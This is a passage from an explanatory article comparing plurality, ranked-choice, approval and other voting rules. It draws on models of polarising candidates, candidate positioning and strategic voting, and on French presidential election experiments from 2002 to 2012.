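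Kurella and Barbaro (2024), in *On the Polarization Premium for radical parties in PR electoral systems*, give a starker example of the effect of counting first choices. Three groups, with 34, 33.5 and 32.5 per cent of the voters, each have a different favourite, and all of them rank a fourth candidate second. This candidate would beat each of the others in a two-way vote but gets no votes under plurality voting. The candidate then turns to divisive politics, rising to first place in the largest group and falling to last in the other two. Two-thirds of the electorate now like this candidate least, but the candidate wins under plurality voting with 34 per cent. Under approval voting, if everyone marked two candidates, the change would cut the candidate's approval from 100 per cent to 34, and the candidate would lose. If everyone marked only a favourite, the candidate would win, just as under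 plurality voting.

### How many second choices does Centre need?

In the 100-voter example, if Centre's own supporters mark nobody else, Centre needs approvals from 16 voters in the other two camps to win, or just over a fifth of those voters.

It may be more realistic to assume that the same share of every camp marks a second choice. Left then gains a few approvals from Centre's supporters, and Centre overtakes Left once the share passes about 22 per cent. That is a low threshold, but real electorates don't always reach it. Alan Durning of Sightline, which prefers ranked-choice voting, collected the available evidence from the first American cities to adopt approval voting. A poll after the 2022 mayoral election in Fargo, North Dakota, suggested that 60 per cent of voters had marked only one of the seven candidates. In the 2021 council primaries in St. Louis, voters marked an average of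 only 1.1 candidates per seat, so probably 90 per cent or more marked just one.

If 40 per cent of the 100 voters marked a second choice, as in Fargo, Centre would win with 55 approvals to Left's 43. If 10 per cent did, as in the St. Louis council primaries, Left would win with about 41 to Centre's 33. The comparison is rough, because voters who mark one candidate out of seven may have different reasons from those who mark one out of three, and some voters mark only one candidate for tactical reasons.

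### Electorates with two hostile camps

The economist Salvatore Barbaro, of the University of Mainz, has systematically studied which rules elect polarising candidates. Barbaro builds on two measures from Gehrlein's *Probabilities of election outcomes with two parameters* (2005). In a three-candidate election, Gehrlein calls a candidate "unifying" if few voters rank them last, and "polarizing" if few rank them in the middle. In the bell-curve example above, only 14 per cent of voters put the polarising candidate in the middle.

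Barbaro (2024), in *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, considers three candidates, A, B and C, and divides the voters into three groups. The first group ranks A first and the second ranks A last. The third group is smaller than either, and no group is a majority. Voters within a group share the same ranking, and each group's ranking is different. There are eight possible patterns of rankings, if those that differ only by swapping the names B and C count as one. A candidate counts as polarising if one of the two large groups ranks them first and the other last. A is polarising in every pattern, and B is too in half of them.

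Barbaro then varies the value of a second place. A first place earns 1 point, a last place earns none, and a second place earns between 0 and 1 points, inclusive. A value of 0 gives plurality voting, and a value of 1/2 gives the Borda count. A value of 1 gives the anti-plurality rule, under which the candidate with the fewest last places wins.

Barbaro (2025), in *Election methods and political polarization*, proves that if a non-polarising candidate wins when second places have a given value, a non-polarising candidate also wins at every higher value. A polarising candidate can get second places only from the small third group of voters, so raising the value of second places mainly helps other candidates.

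The 2024 paper analyses an electorate with groups of 42, 35 and 23 per cent. Its method gives these results for the eight patterns.

| Rule | Patterns in which a polarising candidate wins |
|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 7 of 8 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 6 of 8 |
| Second place worth 1/4 | 5 of 8 |
| Borda count | 3 of 8 |
| Condorcet method | 3 of 8, with no Condorcet winner in one other |
| Anti-plurality rule | 0 of 8 |
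| Approval voting, everyone marks one | 7 of 8 |
| Approval voting, everyone marks two | 0 of 8 |

By these counts, approval voting matches the worst rule in the table if everyone marks one candidate and the best if everyone marks two. The counts are not probabilities, since nothing suggests that the eight patterns are equally common.

"Best" here means only that polarising candidates lose, and they sometimes lose despite having a strong claim to win. In the three patterns where the Borda count and a Condorcet method elect a polarising candidate, that candidate is the first choice of a majority. In one of these patterns, the polarising candidate, A, has 65 per cent of first choices and B has 35. If everyone marks two candidates, B wins with 77 per cent approval to A's 65.

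The Borda count's resistance to polarising candidates can also depend on a candidate with no chance of winning. In an example from Kurella and Barbaro, 60 per cent of voters rank A first and 40 per cent rank B first and A last. Among 100 such voters, if 38 of A's supporters put B second and 22 put C second, A beats B by 120 points to 118. If ten of those 22 put B second instead, B wins by 128 to 120, even though every voter ranks A in the same place as before.

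Approval voting can do worse than plurality voting when groups have different thresholds for approval. In another of the eight patterns, the 42 per cent who support A mark only A, and the 35 per cent who like A least mark only B. The remaining 23 per cent prefer B but also find A acceptable, so they mark both. A wins with 65 per cent approval to B's 58, although B is the first choice of 58 per cent and would win under plurality voting. The voters who mark both candidates thus elect the polarising one, even though they prefer the other. Barbaro leaves open whether it would be rational for them to vote this way, since the model assumes honest voting.

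Barbaro concludes that approval voting has no unambiguous moderating effect, but adds that a model with three candidates can't represent approval voting adequately. In field experiments with more candidates, it has tended to help consensus candidates. The number of candidates may be one reason for the difference, because in the bell-curve model a polarising candidate gains most from plurality voting when many steady rivals split the vote.

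### Where voters draw the line

People seem to set fairly high thresholds for approval. In *Dichotomous Preferences*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used three surveys in which people both rated and approved candidates or parties. Two covered the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022, and the third covered a 2019 regional election in Graz, Austria. They placed each person's threshold halfway between the lowest rating of anyone that person approved and the highest rating of anyone they did not. The median threshold was about 65 per cent of the way up the rating scale in all three surveys. Around 90 per cent of the French respondents and two-thirds of those in Graz had a threshold above their own median rating.

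If voters approved every candidate they rated above 6.5 out of 10, getting similar ratings from different voters would help only candidates who averaged more than 6.5. Perhaps few politicians do in a divided country. In the French experiment of 2012, Baujard and colleagues found that voters approved an average of 2.58 candidates out of ten, and no candidate won approval from half of them. If ratings followed a bell curve, every candidate's average would have been below the threshold, and each would have gained approvals if their ratings had been more spread out around the same average. But a candidate who becomes more divisive seldom keeps the same average, and real ratings needn't follow a bell curve.

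The single threshold is a simplification, because between 10 and 30 per cent of Barbaro and Kurella's respondents, depending on the survey, rated someone they disapproved of at least as highly as someone they approved of. Two of the samples also contained too many young and left-leaning people to represent the whole electorate.

Whether a voter approves of a candidate depends partly on who else is running. Weber's *Approval Voting* shows that voters who know nothing about how others will vote do best to mark every candidate they rate above the average for all the candidates. With three candidates, this means marking the second choice if their rating is closer to the first choice's than to the last's. A voter who rates Left at 9, Centre at 5 and Right at 0 would mark Centre, because the average is about 4.7. If an ally of Left whom the voter rates at 8 joins the race, the average rises to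 5.5 and the voter would no longer mark Centre.

If everyone follows this rule, steadiness may bring no advantage. When one polarising and two steady candidates all average 6, each is above a voter's average half the time and gets 50 per cent approval. Adding an unpopular fourth candidate who averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1, lowers each voter's average. The steady candidates then rise to 81 per cent and the polarising one to 67, so a widely disliked candidate can help an inoffensive one without taking votes from anyone.

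The rule can also hurt a middle candidate. In the 100-voter example, suppose everyone rates their first choice 10, their second 4 and their last 0. Centre has the highest total, with 550 to Left's 432 and Right's 418. But 4 is below the average of the three ratings, so nobody approves their second choice, and Left wins with 40 approvals.

The design of the ballot also matters. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, compared French voters who graded candidates 0, 1 or 2 with others who graded them −1, 0 or +1. The two scales are arithmetically equivalent, but voters used them differently, and the grade at which they began to approve a candidate also differed. The change in labels affected some candidates more than others, which the researchers attribute to the symbolic force of a negative grade. The experiment did not vary the instructions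 for approval voting, but if a minus sign can shift the threshold for approval, asking voters whom they "support" may well produce different results from asking whom they "could accept".

### Candidates whom voters barely know

Few people may dislike a candidate simply because few have heard of them. Being little known is a handicap on an ordinary approval ballot, because a blank counts the same as disapproval. Baujard and colleagues used a similar rule for grades, and told voters on the ballot that an unmarked candidate would receive a zero.

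The bell-curve model illustrates how much approval a candidate can lose by being less well known. At a threshold of 5, candidate A has the approval of 84 per cent of the voters who have an opinion of A. If only 60 per cent of the electorate know A well enough to have an opinion, and the rest leave A blank, A's approval falls to 50 per cent, and B, whom everyone knows, wins with 69 per cent. To catch up, A needs to be known to at least 82 per cent of voters.

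A little-known candidate might not gain many approvals even if voters who don't know the candidate are counted as neutral. The French survey of 2022 recorded a missing rating as 50 out of 100. The typical threshold for approval was about 65, so a candidate rated 50 would still have fallen short for most respondents.

But if voters cross off the candidates they reject, instead of marking those they approve of, a blank counts in the candidate's favour. Weber mentions that many elections in the Soviet Union worked this way, and voters in French villages can cross names off the list for the municipal council. The two ballots are equivalent for a voter with an opinion on every candidate, but very different for a little-known candidate. Only about 10 per cent of voters both know A and rate A below the threshold, so A would stay on 90 per cent of ballots and beat B by 90 to 69.

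## What happens when candidates and voters adapt to the system?

Ranked-choice voting could change who governs even if it nearly always elected the candidate with the most first choices. A centrist who stays out of plurality races for fear of splitting the vote might run. A front-runner might soften a position to attract second choices, and voters might stop abandoning a favourite who trails in the polls. Counting the same ballots under both systems misses these effects, because the candidates and the ballots might have been different under the other system.

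### Two candidates meet in the middle

The economist Harold Hotelling explained in 1929 why two competing shops on a main street tend to end up side by side, and Anthony Downs applied the idea to political parties in 1957. Suppose two candidates care only about winning, and voters are again evenly spread on the line from 0 to 1. If the candidates stand at 0.4 and 0.7, the left one wins with 55 per cent. The right one can move to 0.55 and win with 52.5 per cent, but then the left one can move closer to the centre. At least one candidate has a reason to move unless both stand at 1/2. Economists call that outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither candidate can gain by moving alone.

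With two candidates, plurality, ranked-choice and approval voting work the same way, so on this model they produce equally moderate winners. Atkinson and Ganz, in *Robust Electoral Competition*, think the model fits American politics well for much of the twentieth century. Since then, they argue, candidates have had to win primaries in which voters hold increasingly extreme views. Also, if one party moves away from the median voter, the other can do the same and still win, just as one of two pizza shops can raise its prices once the other has. A third candidate could restore competition, as a third shop would, but only with a realistic chance of winning, which depends on the voting system.

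### When will three or more candidates gather at one point?

The political scientist Gary Cox answered this question in 1987 for scoring rules, under which each place in a voter's ranking earns a fixed number of points. He then studied it for a wide range of electoral systems in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (1990). *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) restates the 1987 theorem for evenly spread voters who rank candidates honestly by distance, and for candidates who want as many points as possible. The reasoning starts with all the candidates at the same position, x.

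1. Voters can't tell the candidates apart and rank them at random. Each candidate therefore receives the average score from each voter.
2. One candidate takes a tiny step to the right. The voters to the right, a share of 1 − x, now rank that candidate first. The voters to the left, a share of x, rank that candidate last.
3. The step doesn't pay if (1 − x) × top score + x × bottom score is no more than the average score. This is the same as saying that x is at least c, where c = (top score − average score)/(top score − bottom score).
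4. By the same argument, a step to the left doesn't pay if x is at most 1 − c. Both conditions can hold only if c is 1/2 or less.

A longer step gains even less, because it leaves more voters closer to the other candidates. With three candidates, the condition gives these results.

| Rule | Points for first, second and third place | c | Where all three can gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | Nowhere |
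| Borda count | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | Only at the median |
| Voting against one candidate | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | Anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 |

Under plurality voting with three candidates, at least one always has a reason to move. If all three stand at the median, any of them can raise their share of the vote from a third to almost half by moving slightly to one side. Cox observed that a candidate who stands alone at either end of the political spectrum gains by moving inwards, so any equilibrium with different positions needs at least two candidates at each end, and therefore at least four in total.

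Under plurality voting, four candidates can settle in pairs at 0.25 and 0.75 on a political spectrum running from 0 to 1. *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (Cahan and Slinko, 2016) studies what happens when voters can also cast a vote against a candidate. If the negative vote counts half as much as the positive one, the pairs move in to 0.375 and 0.625. If the two count equally, all four candidates meet at the median. Candidates move apart to win first-choice votes, but the negative vote gives them a reason to move closer together to avoid being voters' last choice.

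### Which groups can every candidate ignore?

Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, interprets Cox's result in another way. Suppose there are only two policies, Left and Right, and every candidate supports Right. Under a scoring rule, a candidate gains by switching to Left once leftist voters make up more than 1 − c of the electorate. With five candidates under plurality voting, this threshold is a fifth, so a candidate can gain by courting a group of 21 per cent, and a policy that most voters oppose may win. If voters instead vote against one of the five, the threshold is four-fifths. All the candidates can ignore a smaller leftist group, because anyone who switched to Left would be the only candidate the remaining voters vote against.

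For approval voting, Cox found that the threshold is one half, however many candidates run. Suppose there are two policies and all the candidates back Right. If one switches to Left, leftists mark only that candidate and everyone else marks all the others, so the switch pays off only if leftists are a majority. When policies lie on a line, the same reasoning implies that all the candidates move to the median. It assumes that voters mark all the candidates on the nearer side of the dispute and no others, even if the two sides barely differ. Voters who approve any candidate who meets a fixed standard might instead mark everyone or nobody, and a candidate would then gain nothing by moving slightly.

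Voters' freedom to mark any number of candidates affects whether candidates gather at one point. If voters must each cast V votes among K candidates, c is 1 − V/K. Five candidates can gather at one point if each voter must cast three votes, but not if each must cast two.

Myerson also applies the threshold to public spending. Suppose the winner can either hand out an average of one euro per voter or buy a public good worth B euros to every voter. A candidate who expects all the others to promise the public good could offer slightly more than B euros each to a minority just large enough to win. With five candidates, this offer can win under plurality voting unless B is more than 5, and under approval voting unless B is more than 2. This is an argument that approval voting rewards broad appeal, but it assumes that voters see all the candidates as serious contenders, and plurality elections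 often have only two serious contenders.

### Positioning under ranked-choice voting

Ranked-choice voting isn't a scoring rule, so Cox's condition doesn't cover it. Suppose three candidates who only want to win all stand at the median, and one moves slightly to the right. The mover gets almost half the first choices, but one of the other two is eliminated and the third then has a majority, so moving doesn't help. Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak (2015), in *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule*, report that the median is the only point where all the candidates can gather under ranked-choice voting.

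Candidates need not converge on the median, though. Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, describe a model by Steven Callander in which ranked-choice voting has some equilibria where candidates take the median position and others where two candidates stand far apart. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, also concluded from simulations that candidates who want to win under ranked-choice voting may settle away from the median.

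A candidate who faces a centre squeeze can sometimes avoid elimination by moving away from the centre. In the earlier example with rivals at 0.2 and 0.8, a candidate at 0.5 has 30 per cent of first choices and is eliminated. At 0.61 the same candidate still has 30 per cent, but the right-hand rival now has 29.5 per cent and is eliminated instead. The candidate then wins the final round with 59.5 per cent. The winner is 0.11 from the median, whereas either rival would have been 0.3 away.

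This escape isn't always possible. *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) gives an example with two rivals who, when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, stand at 0.3 and 0.75. A third candidate anywhere between them gets 22.5 per cent of first choices and is eliminated, because the left rival gets at least 30 per cent and the right rival at least 25. The third candidate can win only between 0.25 and 0.3, which is further from the centre than the left rival.

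Atkinson and Ganz conclude that repositioning by moderates makes extreme outcomes less frequent under ranked-choice voting but doesn't prevent them. In their model, one partisan is drawn at random from voters on the left, another from voters on the right, and a third candidate stands at the median. When polarisation is mild, the winner is on average much closer to the median voter than if only the two partisans ran. As all voters move away from the centre, this benefit shrinks and eventually disappears, and a moderate who can choose a position must move further from the centre to win.

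Polarisation helps the moderate, however, if only the voters who were already extreme move outwards, because some of the partisan candidates then come from further out and leave more voters to the moderate. In the model, only the moderate can react. Partisans who saw that a moderate was about to win would have reason to move towards the centre, which could produce a more central winner even if the moderate lost.

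Buisseret and Prato also model turnout. In their model, candidates A and B split a majority of the electorate, while a third candidate, C, has the largest group of committed supporters, followed by A and then B. A and B must each choose between exciting their own supporters and appealing to undecided moderates. Voters who aren't keen enough stay at home or leave a candidate unranked.

Ranked-choice voting always gives B, the weaker of the two, more reason to appeal to moderates, because B needs second choices to beat C. But it can give A less reason to. Under plurality voting, A has to beat C on first choices and may need moderates to do so. Under ranked-choice voting, A can rely on second choices from B's voters as long as A stays ahead of B on first choices, and the best way to stay ahead may be to turn out A's own supporters. A has less reason to appeal to moderates when A has many more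 committed supporters than B, party loyalties are strong and voters are not very engaged. So the common argument that seeking second choices makes campaigns more moderate doesn't hold for every candidate.

### Who decides to run?

Dellis and colleagues treat candidates as citizens with known views, who can't credibly promise any policy but their own favourite. Running is costly, and in the basic version of the model people run only to influence policy. Potential candidates' views are either at the median voter's position or at equal distances to its left and right.

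Under plurality and ranked-choice voting, at most two people run. A second candidate on the same side would split that side's vote under plurality voting, and would bear the cost of running without changing the result under ranked-choice voting. Two opponents equally far from the median voter will tie, and they can stay far apart as long as no candidate at the median could enter and win.

With evenly spread voters, the furthest apart the two opponents can stand is 1/6 and 5/6, the ends of the exclusion zone described earlier. This limit is the same under plurality and ranked-choice voting, because the opponents have equal support and the newcomer comes either first or last. The systems can differ when the electorate is lopsided. If the newcomer would have 33 per cent of first choices and the opponents 30 and 37, the newcomer loses under plurality voting but wins under ranked-choice voting.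 The opponents must therefore stand closer together under ranked-choice voting, even though the newcomer may never run. Tomlinson and colleagues likewise note that the moderating effect in this model arises when voters are distributed asymmetrically.

In this model, outcomes under ranked-choice voting are never more polarised than under plurality voting, and are sometimes less so. A Condorcet method would set a stricter limit on polarisation, because a new candidate at the median would beat any two opponents whose positions differed.

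Dellis and Oak (2013), in *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization*, find that giving voters extra votes can increase polarization. In their example, a community elects somebody to set a tax rate, and opinion is concentrated around 50 per cent. Under plurality voting, if opposing candidates stand further apart than 30 and 70 per cent, a candidate at 50 can enter and win. If everyone must cast two votes, these limits widen to 22 and 78 per cent.

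The reason is that two candidates now run on each side. Left-wing voters give their two votes to the two left-wing candidates, and right-wing voters do the same on their side. With the opponents at 22 and 78, the newcomer gets votes only from the 40 per cent of voters who like the newcomer best. Each left-wing candidate also gets votes from 40 per cent, made up of 30 per cent on the left and 10 per cent who are centrists and had to use a second vote, so the newcomer can at best tie.

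Approval voting doesn't force anyone to cast a second vote, but Dellis and Oak find that it too can sustain more polarisation than plurality voting. In the worst case for the centre, voters on each side approve only their own side's candidates, while centrists approve both the centrist newcomer and the candidates on the side nearer to them. Half the voters then approve each side's candidates, so the newcomer wins only if more than half the voters like the newcomer best.

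The finding depends heavily on how people vote. If everyone instead followed Weber's advice and marked each candidate they liked at least as much as the average of the field, almost all voters would mark the newcomer, who would win. The finding also depends on how freely people can enter the race, which is easier in a non-partisan election than in one where each party nominates a single candidate and so keeps its other members off the ballot.

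### Voters who follow the polls

A vote can change the result only if the race is close, so voters who want to influence it concentrate on the candidates who might be in a close race. Under plurality voting, this can make early impressions of who is likely to win self-fulfilling. In the 100-voter example, if polls put Left and Right in front, Centre's supporters have reason to abandon Centre, and Right wins. If polls put Left and Centre in front, Right's supporters have reason to abandon Right, and Centre wins, even though nobody's opinion of the candidates has changed. Myerson uses this reasoning to explain Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to have only two serious candidates.

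Under approval voting, voters never have to abandon their favourite. The economist Jean-François Laslier described a simple strategy, called the leader rule, for large electorates. Voters mark every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, and they also mark the leader if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up. The table shows what happens if all 100 voters follow the rule and each result becomes the next poll. The first poll counts only first choices.

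| Order in the latest poll | Marks for Left | Marks for Centre | Marks for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, Right second | 48 | 60 | 52 |
| Centre first, Right second | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Centre first, Left second | 40 | 60 | 35 |

The last result confirms the poll before it, so voters have no reason to change their ballots. Whenever this happens, the winner is a Condorcet winner. The leader's marks come from everyone who prefers the leader to the runner-up, and the runner-up's come from everyone with the opposite preference. The leader has more marks, so would win a two-way vote between them. Each other candidate's marks come from everyone who prefers that candidate to the leader. There are fewer of these voters than voters who prefer the runner-up to the leader, so the other candidates would also lose to the leader. If there is no Condorcet winner, no result can confirm the poll before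 it, and the order keeps changing.

Roger Myerson and Robert Weber had earlier developed a more general theory, in which voters share beliefs about which candidates might tie and the outcome is consistent with those beliefs. Dellis and Oak report that Myerson and Weber found that approval voting allows less polarisation than plurality voting when voters act strategically. Weber's *Approval Voting* adds that the median voter result for two candidates also holds for more candidates under approval voting, but not under plurality voting.

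Strategic voting can also help a middle candidate win under ranked-choice voting. In the 100-voter example, if eight of Left's 40 supporters put Centre first, Left is eliminated with 32 first choices to Centre's 33, and Centre then beats Right. Left's supporters prefer that to Right's victory under honest voting. They would need to know the likely order of elimination, though, which is harder to predict than who is leading. Buisseret and Prato cite a calculation that a three-candidate race can produce three kinds of decisive near-tie under plurality voting and twelve under ranked-choice voting. In Green-Armytage's simulations in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), of the eight rules tested, ranked-choice voting was the least vulnerable to strategic voting and approval voting was among the most vulnerable.

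Results about strategic voters generally assume that voters have good polls. The leader rule requires voters to agree on which candidates are first and second, and much the same agreement is needed for all supporters of third candidates to desert them under plurality voting. Myatt (2007) shows that when voters have less precise information, only some of them desert, as in the New York Senate race of 1970, where liberal voters remained split. Cox's theorem and the models of entry don't depend on polls of this kind because they assume that people vote honestly, but they do assume that candidates know roughly where voters stand.

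### The Burr dilemma

Approval voting creates a difficulty for two candidates who appeal to the same voters. Suppose 30 voters prefer A to B, another 25 prefer B to A, and all 55 want to stop C, who has 45 supporters. If all 55 mark both A and B, the two tie at 55 and C loses. A's supporters can break the tie by marking only A, and B's supporters can do the same for B. But if everyone in both groups does this, A has 30 votes, B has 25, and C wins. C wins whenever more than 40 per cent of each group mark only their favourite.

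The political scientist Jack Nagel called this the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr. In the 1800 US presidential election, each elector cast two equal votes. The Democratic-Republicans wanted Thomas Jefferson as president and Burr as vice-president, but all 73 of their electors voted for both. The tie went to the House of Representatives, which needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson.

Polls can solve the problem if they clearly show A first and C second. Under the leader rule, B's supporters then mark A as well, A's supporters mark only A, and A wins with 55 votes to C's 45. But if A and B appear tied for first, each group has a reason to mark only its favourite, and C may win. This can hurt a centrist who shares voters with a candidate on one side. Ranked-choice voting avoids the problem in this example because B is eliminated and B's ballots move to A.

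## What happens when the same voters are counted under different systems?

Two elections held under different voting systems also differ in their candidates, issues and voters, so it is hard to tell how much the system contributed to the result. Experiments avoid this problem by asking the same people to vote in several ways, or by collecting ballots detailed enough to count under several systems. *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections* (Lachat and Laslier, 2024) examines when replacing plurality voting would make a difference. In trials at French presidential elections, approval voting and plurality put different candidates first in 2007, but the same candidate first in 2002 and 2012.

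France elects its president in two rounds. Each voter chooses one candidate, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two meet in a run-off two weeks later. Ten or more candidates ran in each of these elections, and several had serious support, so the choice of voting system could easily affect the result.

### The centrist who came third in 2007

In the first round of the 2007 French presidential election, Nicolas Sarkozy of the right won 31.2 per cent of the vote, the Socialist Ségolène Royal 25.9 and the centrist François Bayrou 18.6. Sarkozy then beat Royal by 53 to 47 in the runoff. But polls before the first round suggested that Bayrou would have beaten Sarkozy with 54 or 55 per cent, and Royal with 57 or 58, so he was probably the Condorcet winner.

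Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, describe a test of ranked ballots in Faches-Thumesnil, a small northern town that voted much like the country as a whole. On election day, 960 people ranked the candidates, and 893 of their ballots were valid. On these ballots, Bayrou beat Sarkozy head to head by 52 to 48 and Royal by 60 to 40, but a centre squeeze meant that ranked-choice voting elected Sarkozy.

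The researchers also tried the Coombs rule, which removes the candidate with the most last places, and it elected Bayrou. That result may partly reflect how they treated incomplete ballots. Only 41 per cent of the valid ballots ranked all twelve candidates, and they placed any unranked candidates at the bottom.

### Grading the candidates in Orsay

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who devised majority judgment, ran an experiment the same day in Orsay, a Paris suburb. After people had voted at three polling stations, the two researchers invited them to grade all twelve candidates as "excellent", "very good", "good", "acceptable", "poor" or "to reject". About three-quarters agreed, and 1,733 ballots were valid.

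Grades can be used to compare many systems, because they show which of any two candidates a voter prefers and which candidates the voter would approve if approval required a given minimum grade. The grades seem to have reflected real preferences. When the ballots were counted as a two-way vote between Royal and Sarkozy, Royal got 52.3 per cent, close to the 51.3 per cent she won at the same polling stations two weeks later.

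Bayrou was more popular in Orsay than in France as a whole, winning 25.5 per cent of the official vote there. Balinski and Laraki therefore selected 501 ballots whose first choices resembled the national result. From these they drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots and worked out the winner of each sample under several systems. The table shows how many samples each candidate won when only the three main candidates were included. The last column shows how many Bayrou won when all twelve candidates were included.

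| System | Sarkozy | Royal | Bayrou | Bayrou, with twelve candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 9,261 | 656 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds | 8,154 | 1,078 | 172 | 98 |
| Approval of "very good" or better | 7,919 | 472 | 651 | 658 |
| Majority judgment | 5,008 | 587 | 4,402 | 4,326 |
| Condorcet method | 954 | 138 | 8,390 | 8,329 |
| Borda count | 1,122 | 51 | 8,659 | 9,976 |
| Approval of "good" or better | 30 | 36 | 9,436 | 9,465 |
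| Score voting, 0 to 5 | 260 | 132 | 9,444 | 9,463 |

The remaining samples were ties or had no Condorcet winner. With three candidates and unchanged preferences, a two-round election and ranked-choice voting always elect the same person, because both eliminate the last-placed candidate and then choose between the other two. Bayrou therefore also has 172 wins under ranked-choice voting. On these ballots, ranked-choice voting barely helped a centrist whom a Condorcet method would usually have elected.

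These numbers reflect how secure each lead was within the 501 ballots, not Bayrou's chance of becoming president. Larger samples would have pushed most of the figures towards 0 or 10,000, so 4,402 wins under majority judgment mean that Bayrou and Sarkozy were close. Balinski and Laraki count this middling result in their system's favour because they think a system should not always elect the centre.

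Of the systems in the table, only the Borda count allowed the nine minor candidates to make much difference to Bayrou. They stood mostly to his left and right, and many voters ranked him above those on both sides. He earned a point each time a voter ranked him above one of them, even though none of the nine could win.

### Why the approval threshold changed the winner

Bayrou won 651 samples when approval meant "very good" or better, and 9,436 when "good" was enough, although voters' opinions of him were the same in both counts. Results from the 12th precinct, one of the three Orsay polling stations, show how this can happen. Its official vote was close to the national one, except that Royal and Sarkozy had swapped places.

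| | "Very good" or better (per cent) | "Good" or better (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| Bayrou | 40.8 | 68.6 |
| Sarkozy | 38.0 | 51.3 |

Royal wins at the higher threshold and Bayrou at the lower one. Twenty-eight per cent of voters graded Bayrou exactly "good", compared with 17 per cent for Royal and 13 per cent for Sarkozy. As in the bell-curve model, the candidate with the most grades in the middle gains most when the threshold falls below those grades.

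Many of Bayrou's middling grades came from his rivals' supporters. Across the three polling stations, 34 per cent of the voters who gave Sarkozy their highest grade graded Bayrou at least "very good", and 64 per cent at least "good". Among Royal's supporters, the figures were 40 and 69 per cent. The two camps graded each other much more harshly, and 45 per cent of Royal's supporters graded Sarkozy "to reject".

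Bayrou would have beaten Royal by 53.5 to 46.5 in the 12th precinct, but Royal won there under majority judgment. Both had a median grade of "good", and Royal won the tie-break because more voters graded her above "good" than Bayrou. More voters also graded her below "good", 40 per cent against 31 for Bayrou, but this did not count against her in this case.

The two approval standards are closer than their English translations suggest, because the French grade translated as "good" was *assez bien* ("fairly good") and the one translated as "very good" was *bien* ("good"). Changing the question had a similar effect in a poll the month before the election. Sixty per cent of respondents said Bayrou would make a good president, compared with 59 per cent for Sarkozy and 49 for Royal. When respondents were asked whom they personally wanted to win, Royal led with 36 per cent, followed by Bayrou with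 33 and Sarkozy with 29.

### Approval ballots at polling stations

Approval voting had its first large French trial in 2002, at five polling stations in Orsay and one in the country town of Gy-les-Nonains. Seventy-eight per cent of voters there took part, and they approved an average of 3.15 of the sixteen candidates. In 2007, Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim held another trial at six polling stations elsewhere in France. The 2,836 participants were asked to circle the candidates they supported, and they circled an average of 2.33 out of twelve. The table compares the official first-round vote at the test stations with the approvals.

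| Year | Candidate | Official vote (per cent) | Approvals (per cent of participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Lionel Jospin, Socialist | 19.5 | 40.5 |
| 2002 | Jacques Chirac, right | 18.9 | 36.5 |
| 2002 | Jean-Marie Le Pen, far right | 10.0 | 14.6 |
| 2002 | François Bayrou, centre | 9.9 | 33.5 |
| 2007 | Nicolas Sarkozy, right | 34.1 | 45.2 |
| 2007 | Ségolène Royal, Socialist | 23.6 | 43.7 |
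| 2007 | François Bayrou, centre | 23.0 | 49.7 |
| 2007 | Jean-Marie Le Pen, far right | 7.6 | 11.6 |

In 2002, Le Pen and Bayrou were almost level in the official vote at these stations, but Bayrou had more than twice as many approvals. Le Pen fell from third in the official vote to eleventh in approvals. Nationally, he came second with 16.9 per cent, narrowly ahead of Jospin, and then lost the run-off to Chirac with less than 18 per cent. The trial can't show that Jospin would have won the presidency under approval voting, because he also came first in the official vote where the trial took place.

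The 2002 ballots are also evidence against treating politics as a single line. If every voter had approved only candidates who were adjacent in some shared left-to-right order, at most 137 different ballots would have been possible. Balinski and Laraki count 813 different ballots among the 2,587 valid ones. A line fits the main candidates better. Their grades in Orsay in 2007 come close to the single-peaked pattern, with Bayrou in the centre.

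In 2007, approval voting did move Bayrou from third place to first. But he was more popular at the test stations than nationally, and the results were not adjusted for this. Balinski and Laraki also tried to infer what standard participants used for approval. The number of approvals roughly matched what the Orsay voters would have produced by approving every candidate they graded "very good" or better, or their top-graded candidates if none reached that level. Sarkozy won most of the nationally representative samples at close to that standard. Bayrou's lead in the trial is therefore weak evidence that he would have won a national approval vote among people who applied it.

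Voters in a binding election might have behaved differently. If they had followed the leader rule, with Sarkozy as the expected leader and Royal as the runner-up, the last polls before the first round imply about 55 per cent approval for Bayrou, 51 for Sarkozy and 49 for Royal. Bayrou would then have won, whatever standard voters had for a "good" candidate.

### Inclusive and exclusive candidates in 2012

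The 2012 trial by Baujard and colleagues compared approval voting with three grading scales. Of the 4,319 people who voted at the five polling stations, 2,340 took part. Each participant cast an approval ballot and graded the candidates, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny, from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The table gives the main candidates' places after the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote.

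| Candidate | Official first round | Approval | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande, Socialist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy, right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen, far right | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon, radical left | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2–3 |
| François Bayrou, centre | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Eva Joly, Green | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

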